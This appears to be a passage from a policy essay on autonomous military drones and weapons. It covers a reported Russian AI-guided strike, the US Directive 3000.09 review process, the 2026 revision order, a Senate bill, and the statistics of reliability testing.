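It is less clear which drones these computers came from. Tom's Hardware reports that investigators recovered them from this attack and from intact test drones. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* mentions only the wreckage of other Russian drones. New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two drones that failed to explode. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in their article.

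Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that it had made the computers, but this is not evidence of what the software did. The rest of the case comes from Ukrainian investigators, who belong to one side in the war, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it, according to Outlook India. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind, though in Rzeczpospolita's version she added the condition that the findings hold up. Russia was probably testing drones in Zaporizhzhia that pick their own final targets. This drone was likely one of them, but that is less certain.

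Even if software was flying the drone, the three people died because it hit a building on its way to the target, not because the software mistook them for something else. A pilot watching the video might have pulled up or called off the attack. However, people chose to attack propane tanks at a petrol station, which could easily have killed civilians even if the attack had gone to plan.

How much of the choice passed to the software is also debatable. If an operator picked this petrol station as the target, choosing a propane tank within it is a little like choosing which part of a vehicle to hit, and the drone might count as semi-autonomous. If the drone would have attacked any propane tank in the district, it was selecting targets. The object types in the code suggest that it was selecting targets, but this depends mostly on how far from the programmed point it would search.

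### What else a drone could do

Engineers have to decide before the flight what a drone will do when its link fails. Continuing the attack is only one possibility.

| Response | Cost to the force using it | Danger to others |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Loses the attack; the drone needs spare battery and a way to navigate home | Friendly troops, if it comes back with live explosives |
| Loiter until the link returns | Uses up battery; the target may leave, and the enemy has longer to shoot | People below, if the battery runs out |
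| Abort by landing or crashing | Loses the attack and usually the drone, which the enemy may recover | Anyone near the place where it comes down |
| Continue to the marked target | Loses the chance to correct or cancel the attack | Anyone who comes near the target after the link fails |
| Continue by finding a new target | Loses control over what the drone attacks | Anyone near something that the software takes for a target |

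Returning makes sense for an expensive reconnaissance drone, but less for a cheap one that carries explosives and has no battery to spare. Loitering works best when the interruption is short. Aborting lets the enemy protect its targets at little expense by jamming the link, though it seems the safest option. If guided drones hit 75 per cent of their targets while the link holds, and jammers cut the link in 60 per cent of attacks, the overall hit rate would be 30 per cent if every drone that lost its link had to abort.

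An enemy can trigger any rule that depends on a lost link by switching on a jammer, and can choose where to do it. On the patrol boat, by contrast, the captain judged whether the conditions were met. If the drones are set to abort, the jammer protects whatever is near it. If they are set to search for new targets, it leaves them to do so without human supervision, perhaps near decoys or civilians.

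Some designs temporarily avoid the choice. One guidance system that CSIS describes has a cruise control that lets the pilot hold the drone's height, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed zone, then look for a target on the far side. A person still selects the target, but the cruise control doesn't help if the jammer is at the target. Another solution is to trail a fibre-optic cable behind the drone, which provides a link that radio jamming cannot disrupt. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, reports that both sides adopted such drones and that countermeasures are already in development. The cable also limits how far a drone can fly.

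### The American rule on lost communications

The 2012 text of the US directive on autonomous weapons required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone that lost its link could therefore continue towards a truck its operator had selected, but could not switch to another.

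At least the substance of this rule survives in the 2023 text's definitions. A drone that starts to choose new targets when its link fails does not count as semi-autonomous, even if a pilot supervised it closely until then, so its makers would normally have to seek the senior approval required for autonomous weapons. Neither text bans such a drone outright.

Both texts also require a weapon to complete its attack within the time that its commander and operator intended, and the 2023 version adds a limit on area. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or seek further input from its operator, so if it has lost its link, it has to stop.

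These rules bind only the United States. CSIS found in 2025 that Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon system, although in practice its forces still had people make the decisions to attack.

### Whether the trigger coincides with the weakness

Critics object to relying on software when the link is lost. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in April 2026 that autonomy is most useful where communications fail, but that AI is also most fragile there and no person can step in. The group concluded that the arguments for and against autonomous attacks come from "the same set of facts".

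On the technical side, ARI argues that learned classifiers are unreliable on data unlike their training data. For example, a model trained on overhead images of Houston would do poorly over Russia or Germany, where the landscape differs. It could give a wrong answer with high confidence, and once a drone has lost its link, no operator can question that answer.

Jamming disrupts radio and satellite navigation but does not blur a camera's image, so the software should recognise a target equally well in a jammed field and a quiet one if the two look alike. Jamming and poor recognition occur together mostly because an army puts its jammers around things it wants to protect and tends to hide those things as well. In Zaporizhzhia, according to Tom's Hardware, the defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. A drone that no longer recognises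 the tanks may find no target, or it may identify something else as one.

CSIS says recognition software can spot decoys and camouflaged equipment that fool the human eye, but it also lists camouflaged and fast-moving targets among those AI still struggles to recognize. It adds that developers have to keep retraining the models as the enemy changes its tactics. ARI therefore seems right that jamming and poor recognition will often occur together, though not that they must.

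The longer a drone flies without an operator, the more the operator's absence matters. For a drone that is 15 seconds from a marked truck, the main danger is that someone walks into its path. An expert in UNN's article warns that if a drone has to fly 200 kilometres by itself, an error along the way could make it a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

The military reply is that the alternatives are worse. ARI itself accepts that a drone without autonomy is useless in a jammed area. CSIS calls replacing people at the front an "existential necessity" for Ukraine, which has far fewer soldiers than Russia. A pilot is also not much of a safeguard under jamming, because the video may break up or arrive two or three seconds late. If terminal guidance raises the success rate from roughly 15 per cent to roughly 75 per cent, a force goes from between five and six failures for every hit to one failure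 for every three hits, and far fewer explosives land where nobody intended.

This is a convincing defence of drones that follow a marked target, but a much weaker one of drones that search for a target themselves. The hit rates come mainly from attacks in which a pilot had picked the target, so they do not measure how often the software would have picked a lawful one. A force that wants its drones to keep searching after the link fails would need evidence from the conditions in which links fail, including the camouflage, decoys and civilians the drones would encounter.

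## The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons

In the United States, a drone that searches for its own targets normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before troops can use it in operations. This requirement comes from Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Defense Secretary Ash Carter signed in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved a new version in January 2023. President Donald Trump ordered another revision in June 2026, due by 3 September, but as of early December the 2023 version appears to be the latest available to the public.

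That version kept the original approach. While his office was rewriting the directive, Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense that its "fundamental approach" was still sound. When the Department of Defense announced the update, it cited both advances in technology and its own requirement to reissue directives after a certain time.

### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive applies to weapons, lethal or not, with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, from design to use in combat. It excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and mines. The CAPTOR mine, which could find and attack submarines without supervision, would therefore fall outside the directive.

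Every weapon within its scope needs testing and a legal review. Senior review is a further step, and four kinds of weapon can skip it:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised systems that defend crewed vehicles, ships or bases against attacks that are very fast or very numerous
- operator-supervised systems that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles on operations
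- autonomous systems that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, for example by jamming a drone's radio

The two exemptions for defensive systems apply only if the system selects equipment, not people, as its targets.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The patrol boat's gun, in automatic mode against drones and missiles | No | A sailor supervises it, and it defends a crewed boat |
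| A drone that continues to the truck its pilot marked | No | A person selected the target |
| A drone designed to look for another truck if it loses the marked one | Yes | It has an autonomous mode |
| A drone that searches an area for any tank of a given model | Yes | A person chose only a type of target |
| The same drone, approved for open desert and now meant for a city | Probably | The surroundings differ substantially from those in the approval |

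Whether a weapon is exempt from senior approval depends on how a force intends to use it. If the navy sent the patrol boat to shoot down drones as they left an enemy harbour, the gun would no longer be defending the boat and would need approval. Combatant commanders are responsible for keeping exempt weapons within their exemptions.

The exemption for defensive systems makes sense, since they have little time to act and forces have decades of experience with them. But the exemption depends on the weapon's intended target. The Patriots that killed three allied airmen in 2003 were deployed to stop missiles, and they misidentified the airmen's aircraft. A new system of the same kind could qualify for the exemption today, so the senior officials might never review a weakness in its identification criteria.

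The service building a weapon makes the first judgment about whether it is exempt. A working group of officials from across the Pentagon can advise, but only if the service asks. The under secretary for acquisition has to ensure that services document each exemption, so there is at least a record to check.

### What the officials must verify

Formal development begins once the early design work is complete. Fielding means making a weapon, even a prototype, available for operations, and does not include tests, exercises or experiments. A service can therefore experiment with an early design without senior approval, but needs that approval before making it available for operations.

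All three officials must agree at each review.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Human judgment | The design gives people what they need to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the equipment, tactics and training allow it |
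| Limits of time and area | The weapon is designed to finish within them, or else stop or ask for input | No separate item |
| Risks to anything other than the target | The design and plan of use account for them | No separate item |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that the system can be quick to reprogram |
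| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate and the controls are clear |
| AI principles | Plans exist for following the department's principles | Use of the weapon will follow them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The development review mostly examines plans, while the fielding review requires evidence. The directive gives no numerical thresholds for either review, although the under secretary for research oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for reliability. The directive aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", so if a drone attacks the wrong kind of vehicle in one of 50 tests, officials have to decide whether a two per cent error rate is acceptable for that drone.

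The rules on software changes are also hard to apply. Before fielding, tests must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. However, a weapon needs a new senior review, both before development and before fielding, if its algorithms, targets, mission, surroundings or likely enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from those the officials approved. An American developer that retrained its recognition models as often as Ukrainian developers do could treat each new version as a routine correction or as a new weapon, depending on how it interpreted "substantially". Small updates could also add up to a very different weapon even if none of them seemed substantial.

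### Waivers and withdrawal

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Any one of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman can request a waiver. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts, and in a war a commander could call almost any new weapon urgent. But the waiver removes only the senior review, and the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply.

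Approvals have no expiry date. The services must monitor whether changes in a weapon or its surroundings call for more testing, and senior officials could presumably withdraw an approval if the results were bad. But the directive does not specify when they must do so, or who can suspend a weapon in the meantime. Its rules for approving a type of weapon are much more detailed than its rules for withdrawing that approval.

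Some recent evidence suggests that monitoring is uneven. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each responsible for a different military AI project. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Four said their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's 2021 tenets for responsible AI. The survey covered only ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of the ten were at an early stage, and not all were weapons, so it cannot show how often autonomous weapons go unmonitored.

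The office that helps teach the department's guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but had filled only three posts by February 2026. According to KJZZ, the GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. The tenets are also only in a memo, which Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review, said shows what the department wants but does not have the force of an instruction.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

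The directive's central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense repeats the phrase in both reviews. The directive's glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "target selection", but not "appropriate" or "human judgment".

The sentence requires less than people often assume. It calls for judgment rather than control, so a commander can meet it before launch and have no way to intervene afterwards. The commander may approve a search area hours before the weapon attacks, without seeing any of its targets. "The use of force" could also mean a whole attack on that area rather than each shot. A weapon can therefore meet the requirement with no human in the loop to approve each shot, or on the loop to supervise and stop the attack.

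The American diplomats who defended the phrase in 2016 had a good argument, because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. A rule loose enough for a warship under attack from fast missiles would be far too loose for a drone that spends an hour looking for vehicles near a town, and it would be hard to write one sentence that suited both. Officials reviewing a particular weapon can see its test results and plan of use, but nobody drafting a general policy in 2012 could have seen them.

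Other rules accompanying the phrase require weapons to have clear controls and show operators what state the weapon is in, and require operators to be trained in what the weapon can and cannot do. Like the limits on time and area, these rules exclude some designs however "appropriate" is interpreted.

Officials must verify that a weapon allows an appropriate level of human judgment. The objection is that the directive gives them no prior standard for what is appropriate, so whatever they approve counts as appropriate.

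Suppose officials approve a drone that may search for tanks for five minutes after launch, because the commander will know roughly what is in the area during that time. A year later, the manufacturer wants to extend the search to 40 minutes, long enough for a convoy of refugees to arrive. If the officials wrote down why five minutes was acceptable, the manufacturer would have to explain why 40 is acceptable too. If they recorded only that the level of human judgment was "appropriate", they could use the same word for the new version, and nobody could show that they had lowered the standard.

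Three officials from different offices are less likely than one to relax a standard, since each can block the approval. But all three serve under the same defence secretary, who may badly want the weapon. The directive does not require them to publish their decisions or their reasons, so outsiders can't compare decisions.

The need for flexibility is a reason to set different standards for different weapons, but not to leave a weapon's standard unwritten until the weapon is ready. The officials could set the standard at the development review, in terms such as how long the weapon may search or how much a commander must know about the area, and check the finished weapon against it before fielding. Under the directive, the development review already covers how forces expect to use the weapon, but nobody has to write down what level of judgment that use calls for.

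### A doctrine in which AI acts first

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, which describes how US forces choose what to attack. The Pentagon did not publish the document, but Bloomberg's reporters read it, and NDTV ran their account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

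Doctrine guides how commanders plan and fight, but it does not authorize weapons. Under the directive, a weapon that acted first while a person monitored it would at most count as operator-supervised, and it would still need senior review unless an exemption applied. The new chapter therefore changes what the forces expect to have, but the rules on what they may field stay the same.

The doctrine acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it does not supply any. Planners can therefore begin to prepare for attacks that AI initiates before anyone has written the conditions under which it may do so. This is less alarming because the chapter is about the future rather than current procedures, but expectations can influence what the services ask industry to build. The same edition has new material on reducing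 harm to civilians, which a Joint Staff spokesperson described as a key update.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This could describe current practice without contradicting the doctrine, but as a rule it would be much stricter than the directive, which lets autonomous weapons select and attack targets once the weapons have approval. It also fits poorly with Phalanx, which selects and attacks targets in automatic mode, unless "AI" excludes older rule-based software. A statement to a reporter does not bind the department.

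NDTV reports that the Pentagon updated the doctrine in September 2024, but the only edition available to the public dates from 2018. Allies, manufacturers and members of the public who want to know what American forces expect from AI must rely on leaks and press statements.

### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The department must then review the directive every year to keep up with AI.

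Trump's instructions leave the update's content largely open. The update must ensure that the department adopts AI deliberately and that the systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It must also follow the four parts of the memorandum's general policy: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies are to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Under assurance, they must ensure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that no supplier can disable or alter it without the government's approval.

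The Pentagon could shorten the senior review and say that this serves adoption, or add tests and say that this serves assurance. The memorandum does not mention the senior review or the phrase about human judgment. Trump complains that earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy", but does not name the directive as an example. The Pentagon therefore has to decide which barriers are unnecessary, even when those barriers limit its own choices.

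The definition of controllability could make the rules stricter. The White House defines it as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can do this with a drone that has lost its link, or with an ordinary homing missile after launch. Taken literally, the definition would exclude weapons that the directive has always allowed. The drafters probably meant something looser, such as being able to correct or withdraw a type of weapon after seeing how it performs. "As needed" allows either reading, and a revised directive would have to choose between them.

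Under the timetable, the Pentagon would also have rewritten its rules for approving weapons before it had standard methods for testing national security AI. Intelligence and defence officials had 120 days to submit those methods, which put their deadline in early October, a month after the deadline for the directive.

### Weapons or the software that directs them

In *Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS analysis of the coming revision, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande welcome the directive's first fixed schedule for revisions but argue that the update will matter only if it changes the definition of an autonomous weapon system. They think people apply the definition mainly to the drone or missile that explodes. But other software increasingly combines the sensor data, chooses the targets and assigns drones to them. They want the definition to cover any software that can select and engage targets without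 further action by a person, whether it runs in a munition or a command post.

Suppose a program in a headquarters analyzes video from 50 drones, selects a truck and orders the nearest armed drone to hit it. No person selects the truck, and the drone only follows an instruction, so a review of the drone alone would miss the most important decision. But the program's developer could argue that the program is not a weapon system because it carries no explosives, and that the directive therefore does not apply to it.

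The directive may already cover part of this. Its "operator" is a person, so a drone that takes its targets from a program would not qualify as semi-autonomous. But clearer wording would help, especially now that the targeting doctrine describes future AI that initiates actions.

However, CSIS goes too far in also including any military software agent "whose actions can lead to a kill". That could cover a program that schedules fuel deliveries, and three senior officials could not review every such program. The narrower test, whether software can select and engage targets without a person, would cover most of the systems that need review. Just Security also argued in July for updating the existing definitions without an overhaul.

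Bondar and Mande also warn against delay, writing that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia learns from each autonomous system it uses in Ukraine. In support, they say Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, though elsewhere in the same analysis they write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone. Their point about learning holds despite this inconsistency. They propose experimenting in American training and exercises, which the directive already permits without approval for fielding.

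### Senator Gallego's questions

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions and asked for answers within two weeks. In the letter, Gallego expressed concern that a hurried revision could shorten testing and endanger American troops, allies and civilians (Senator Gallego's office, 2026).

Ninety days is less time than the previous revision took. Breaking Defense reported details of that revision in May 2022, and it took effect in January 2023, so the work lasted at least eight months. Gallego had reason to ask what analysis the department had done, although a short deadline does not prove that the result will be careless, particularly if officials had already started work.

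His most original point is that an accident in a country where American forces are based could lead its government to restrict bases or overflights. An enemy could therefore benefit from fooling an autonomous weapon into killing civilians or allied troops, even if the attack had no other military value. The directive does require tests against enemies who use decoys and false signals. But a weapon's average performance is a poor measure of this danger, because an enemy that wants only one incident can keep trying even if the weapon rejects 999 of every 1,000 decoys.

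Gallego asks whether, and how regularly, the Pentagon has briefed allies on autonomous weapons that it fields in or moves through their territory. The 2023 directive gives these governments no part in the review. Every member of the working group must be an American official or serving member of the US forces, and the directive's rules on other countries concern sales and transfers. But a host country knows things that the three American officials may not, such as how its aircraft behave and which lack working identification equipment. The Tornado's crew died partly because nobody had combined such knowledge.

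He also asks whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys such systems for several services, has staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. According to CSIS, the group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 included roughly $54 billion for it. Even if only a small part of that paid for weapons that need senior review, the officials who conduct those reviews would have many more cases to consider.

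### The Senate committee's defence bill

Congress could write the review into law, which would prevent the Pentagon from changing it. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual defence policy bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft's provisions on autonomy, which largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee's Republican majority accepted the provisions. The draft does not oppose autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

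It keeps the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment, but adds a list of things that a system must do:

- allow human operators to supervise it
- provide a way to intervene or end an attack
- have a fail-safe that lets people take manual control
- give its controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy

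The list improves on the bare phrase because an inspector can check whether a weapon has a stop control or keeps a log. But it describes only what the machine must provide, and a machine can meet every requirement even if its operator is unable to use what it provides. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could already hold fire, so only the item on monitoring data might have helped them. Whether it would have helped depends largely on whether "adequate" data includes evidence from outside the system.

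The list could also rule out some weapons that the directive permits. Nobody can supervise or take manual control of a drone whose link has failed. If the final law applied these requirements throughout an attack, it would forbid drones that search for targets under jamming. A drone could comply even if its radio never worked near the target if the law required only that the equipment be present.

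The requirement for records may be the most useful, given how little data the Defense Science Board had on the 2003 accidents. The committee also wants a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially informative because they are usually more common than accidents. If a system labelled 30 friendly aircraft as missiles and operators caught every error, the repository would show a serious fault even though no accidents had occurred.

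The bill would turn the existing senior review into law and set criteria for testing. It relies partly on the Pentagon's operational test office for this, but the department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Writing the review into law would have a significant effect given Trump's order for annual revisions, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive but would need Congress to change a statute.

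A law that requires compliance with "Pentagon policy" could leave a gap, because its requirements change whenever the policy does. A separate U.S. Senate bill avoids this in one place by defining the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI "as in effect on January 1, 2025". Later edits to the plan would not change the law's meaning, but the law would also exclude later improvements.

The committee abandons flexibility for nuclear weapons and would unconditionally prohibit the use of autonomy and AI in any decision to launch or detonate one. No official could later find that the circumstances justified an exception. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee left out a ban on using them to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. A person would still decide whether to launch, but AI might have drawn up the target list.

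### Where the revision and the bill stand

The deadline for the new directive passed on 3 September 2026. Three months later, the Pentagon appears to have neither published a revised text nor officially announced one. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the revision without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. It published the 2023 version, so the lack of a public revision is weak evidence of delay. Nobody outside the government can say whether the 2023 rules are still in force or what any revision changed.

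It is also unclear whether the Senate provisions will become law. The committee has approved them, but both chambers of Congress must still agree on a final text and the president must sign it. In early October, National Law Review still considered it uncertain whether the final act would include the committee's proposal for a new robotics command, which was only in the Senate's version.

In the meantime, the Pentagon has sped up other approvals. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo on counter-drone equipment that Hegseth signed on 28 September. Under the memo, legal reviews of such weapons should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the necessary information. Officials can give interim approval when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable, and they must weigh both the danger of delay and the danger of using the system.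 An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

Many of these systems would be exempt from senior review anyway, because they defend people against drones while an operator supervises. There is also good reason to hurry, since a base without defences can lose people while it waits for approval. But if only a refusal needs a signed explanation, a tired or nervous official has a reason to approve.

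The memo also directs approvers to use test results and clearances from other parts of the government when commanders face the same threat. This avoids duplicate work, but bases that face the same drones can have very different friendly traffic nearby. A system that performed perfectly at a remote desert post could be dangerous beside a civil airport, so approvers should also compare the traffic before they reuse a result.

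Responsibility for approvals may also shift soon. Hegseth's Project Agincourt is meant to create an Autonomous Warfare Command with some of the powers of a military service. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should begin work by 1 October 2027. Project leaders plan to discuss its powers with Congress by the end of December 2026. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, Hegseth could delegate the powers he already has, according to the project leaders' memo of 30 November.

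The 2023 directive mostly keeps the services that develop weapons apart from the combatant commands that use them. Special Operations Command already does both. If the new command does too, the people who most want a weapon could also prepare the evidence that it is ready. The three senior officials would then provide more of the independent scrutiny, unless the revised directive has changed their role.

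## How much testing shows that a system is ready

American forces must test an autonomous weapon in realistic conditions before fielding it, but Directive 3000.09 sets no pass mark for those tests. Requiring the weapon to be "reliable" is not enough, because no test result would clearly show that it had failed to meet that requirement. A testable requirement must specify what counts as a failure, how often the weapon may fail, how confident the testers must be, and where the weapon will operate.

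### Writing a pass mark

Suppose an air base wants a gun with an automatic mode for shooting down drones. The commander's main worry is that it will fire at a friendly or civil aircraft, so that is the first failure to define. The requirement might be that the gun fires at fewer than one in 100 such aircraft passing this base, and that tests must show this with 95 per cent confidence.

Whether one in 100 is good enough depends on how many aircraft pass while the gun is in automatic mode. If 20 pass each day and the gun is always in automatic mode, a one per cent failure rate means 73 shots at friendly or civil aircraft a year. If the crew uses automatic mode only during attacks, for a total of one hour a year, it means one such shot in about 120 years. Such shots would be more frequent if the base launched its own fighters during an attack. Even so, stricter limits on switching to automatic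 mode reduce the level of reliability that testing has to show.

The commander also needs a limit on how many drones the gun may miss, because a gun that never fired would meet the first requirement.

### The zero-failure rule

The simplest test requires a run of trials without a failure. In each trial, an aircraft flies past while the gun is prevented from firing, and the testers record whether it would have fired. If the gun's true failure rate is p, its chance of passing one trial is 1 − p. Its chance of passing all n trials is (1 − p)^n if the rate stays the same and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others.

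A gun that is exactly at the maximum failure rate could still get through by luck. For 95 per cent confidence, the testers choose n so that the chance of this is no more than five per cent:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

A maximum rate of one per cent requires at least 299 trials, and a maximum of 0.1 per cent requires at least 2,995. Dividing three by the maximum rate gives almost the same answers.

The 95 per cent means that a gun with a failure rate of one per cent or more will pass at most one time in 20. It is not the chance that a gun that passed is good enough. Suppose the base tests 100 designs, of which 90 fail one per cent of the time and ten never fail. All ten good designs will pass, along with four or five of the others, so nearly a third of the designs that pass will be bad.

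### Good guns that fail and bad guns that pass

The table shows how often guns with different true failure rates would pass tests of three lengths if a single failure is enough to reject a gun.

| True failure rate | 30 trials | 299 trials | 2,995 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 86% | 22% | Almost never |
| 1% | 74% | 5% | Almost never |
| 5% | 21% | Almost never | Almost never |

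A gun that fails 0.5 per cent of the time fails half as often as the base allows, but it has only about a 22 per cent chance of passing the 299-trial test. If it doesn't pass, the base goes without a good gun. Cutting the test to 30 trials mostly solves that problem, but a gun that fails five per cent of the time then has about a 21 per cent chance of passing.

The testers can reduce both errors only by running more trials. If they allow one failure, they need 473 trials for the same confidence, and the good gun's chance of passing rises to about 32 per cent. To pass it about four times in five, they would need to run roughly 1,950 trials and allow up to 12 failures. At ten trials a day, that would take more than six months.

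Short tests are also easy to pass with repeated attempts. A gun that fails in five per cent of trials has about a 52 per cent chance of completing at least one of three 30-trial tests without a failure. Whoever certifies the gun therefore needs to know about every attempt, including the failed ones.

A short test with few failures can also look more reassuring than it should. One error in 50 tests suggests an error rate of two per cent, but the true rate could be as high as nine per cent at the same level of confidence.

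### The same system somewhere else

A system's failure rate depends on its environment. Suppose the gun passes 299 trials without a failure, but 290 were over open desert and only nine over a town. The nine trials by themselves cannot rule out a failure rate of 28 per cent over towns. If the gun has to work in four quite different environments, the safest plan is to run 299 trials in each, or 1,196 in all.

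Learned models are especially unreliable in unfamiliar surroundings, and more varied training data does not fully solve this. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which developers train a weapon on many kinds of landscape but validate it only in temperate parts of Europe. As they keep adjusting it to do well there, they may unintentionally make it worse in the tropics, even though its training data included tropical images. The example gives a good reason to be suspicious of a test that developers have used many times to improve a system, because the results partly reflect how well they have learned to pass that test.

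Engineers can sometimes argue that two environments are alike in every way that matters. A radar that tracks aircraft over one flat desert will probably track them over another. This argument is harder to make for a learned model because it has no written criteria to inspect.

### An enemy who looks for the failures

Even in the right environment, 299 trials may provide much less information than 299 independent trials would. If testers fly one helicopter along the same route 299 times on a clear afternoon, they learn a lot about that helicopter on that route but little about a transport aircraft in rain. A single unusual condition that afternoon could also affect every result. The formula would still give 95 per cent confidence, even though the trials would not justify it.

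An adaptive enemy causes a more serious problem. Suppose the gun misses one drone in 100 during tests, always when a drone approaches very low from behind the same row of hangars. An enemy who sends drones from random directions will lose 99 of every 100, but one who notices that a drone got through will send the next 50 the same way, and the gun may miss all of them. The gun hasn't changed, but the tests measured its miss rate over a sample of possible attacks, and the enemy is no longer choosing attacks at random.

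More trials of the same kind would measure the average more precisely but wouldn't help much against this enemy. Testers can instead give a skilled team time to study the gun and look for ways to beat it. The team would produce a list of weaknesses and how long each took to find, rather than a failure rate, so officials need a different kind of pass mark. They might require that a team with the enemy's likely resources fail to find a repeatable way past the gun in four weeks. The Senate committee's bill, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, seems to call for this kind of testing when it mentions "adaptive adversaries".

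### A new version of the software

A software update can change the failure rate, so trials of the old version don't directly measure the new version's rate. Repeating all of them is often impractical. At ten trials a day, a 299-trial test takes about a month, so a developer who updates the software every two weeks would never finish testing a version before replacing it.

Some updates need much less than a full test. If engineers fix a spelling mistake on the operator's screen and can show that no other code changed, the old evidence still applies. For larger changes, they can replay recordings of earlier trials through the new version and look for cases where its decisions differ. This is quick and useful, but it covers only recorded situations, and a retrained model may behave differently in others.

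Refusing all updates isn't safe either. Enemies change their drones and camouflage, so a gun with unchanged software can fail more often this year than last. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list the gradual loss of performance after deployment as one of the problems that set modern AI apart from older automated weapons. A sensible approval would specify which updates need a replay of old recordings, which need new trials, and how long a result stays valid without updates.

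### The memo on counter-drone approvals

Testing takes time, and drones may attack a base while it waits for equipment. Hegseth's September memo, which the Pentagon released on 2 October 2026, follows this reasoning. It covers counter-drone systems generally, including passive sensors and jammers as well as autonomous weapons. The memo speeds up standing approval but does not change the rules for operational use, including who may switch a gun to automatic mode.

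*Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo requires officials to treat delay in approving equipment as an operational risk. Every step in the approval process must have a named owner, a deadline and a route for escalation, according to the Pentagon's announcement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted. If an official does not act on a request within 30 days, the person who made it must notify the defence secretary's office. The signed explanations for refusals go to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work.

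Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. According to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. The corrections mostly concern lawyers. Services now send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser; the earlier version named a deputy general counsel. The task force's spokesman told Vincent that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy". Under the new routing, the task force also handles some of the paperwork meant to check the equipment.

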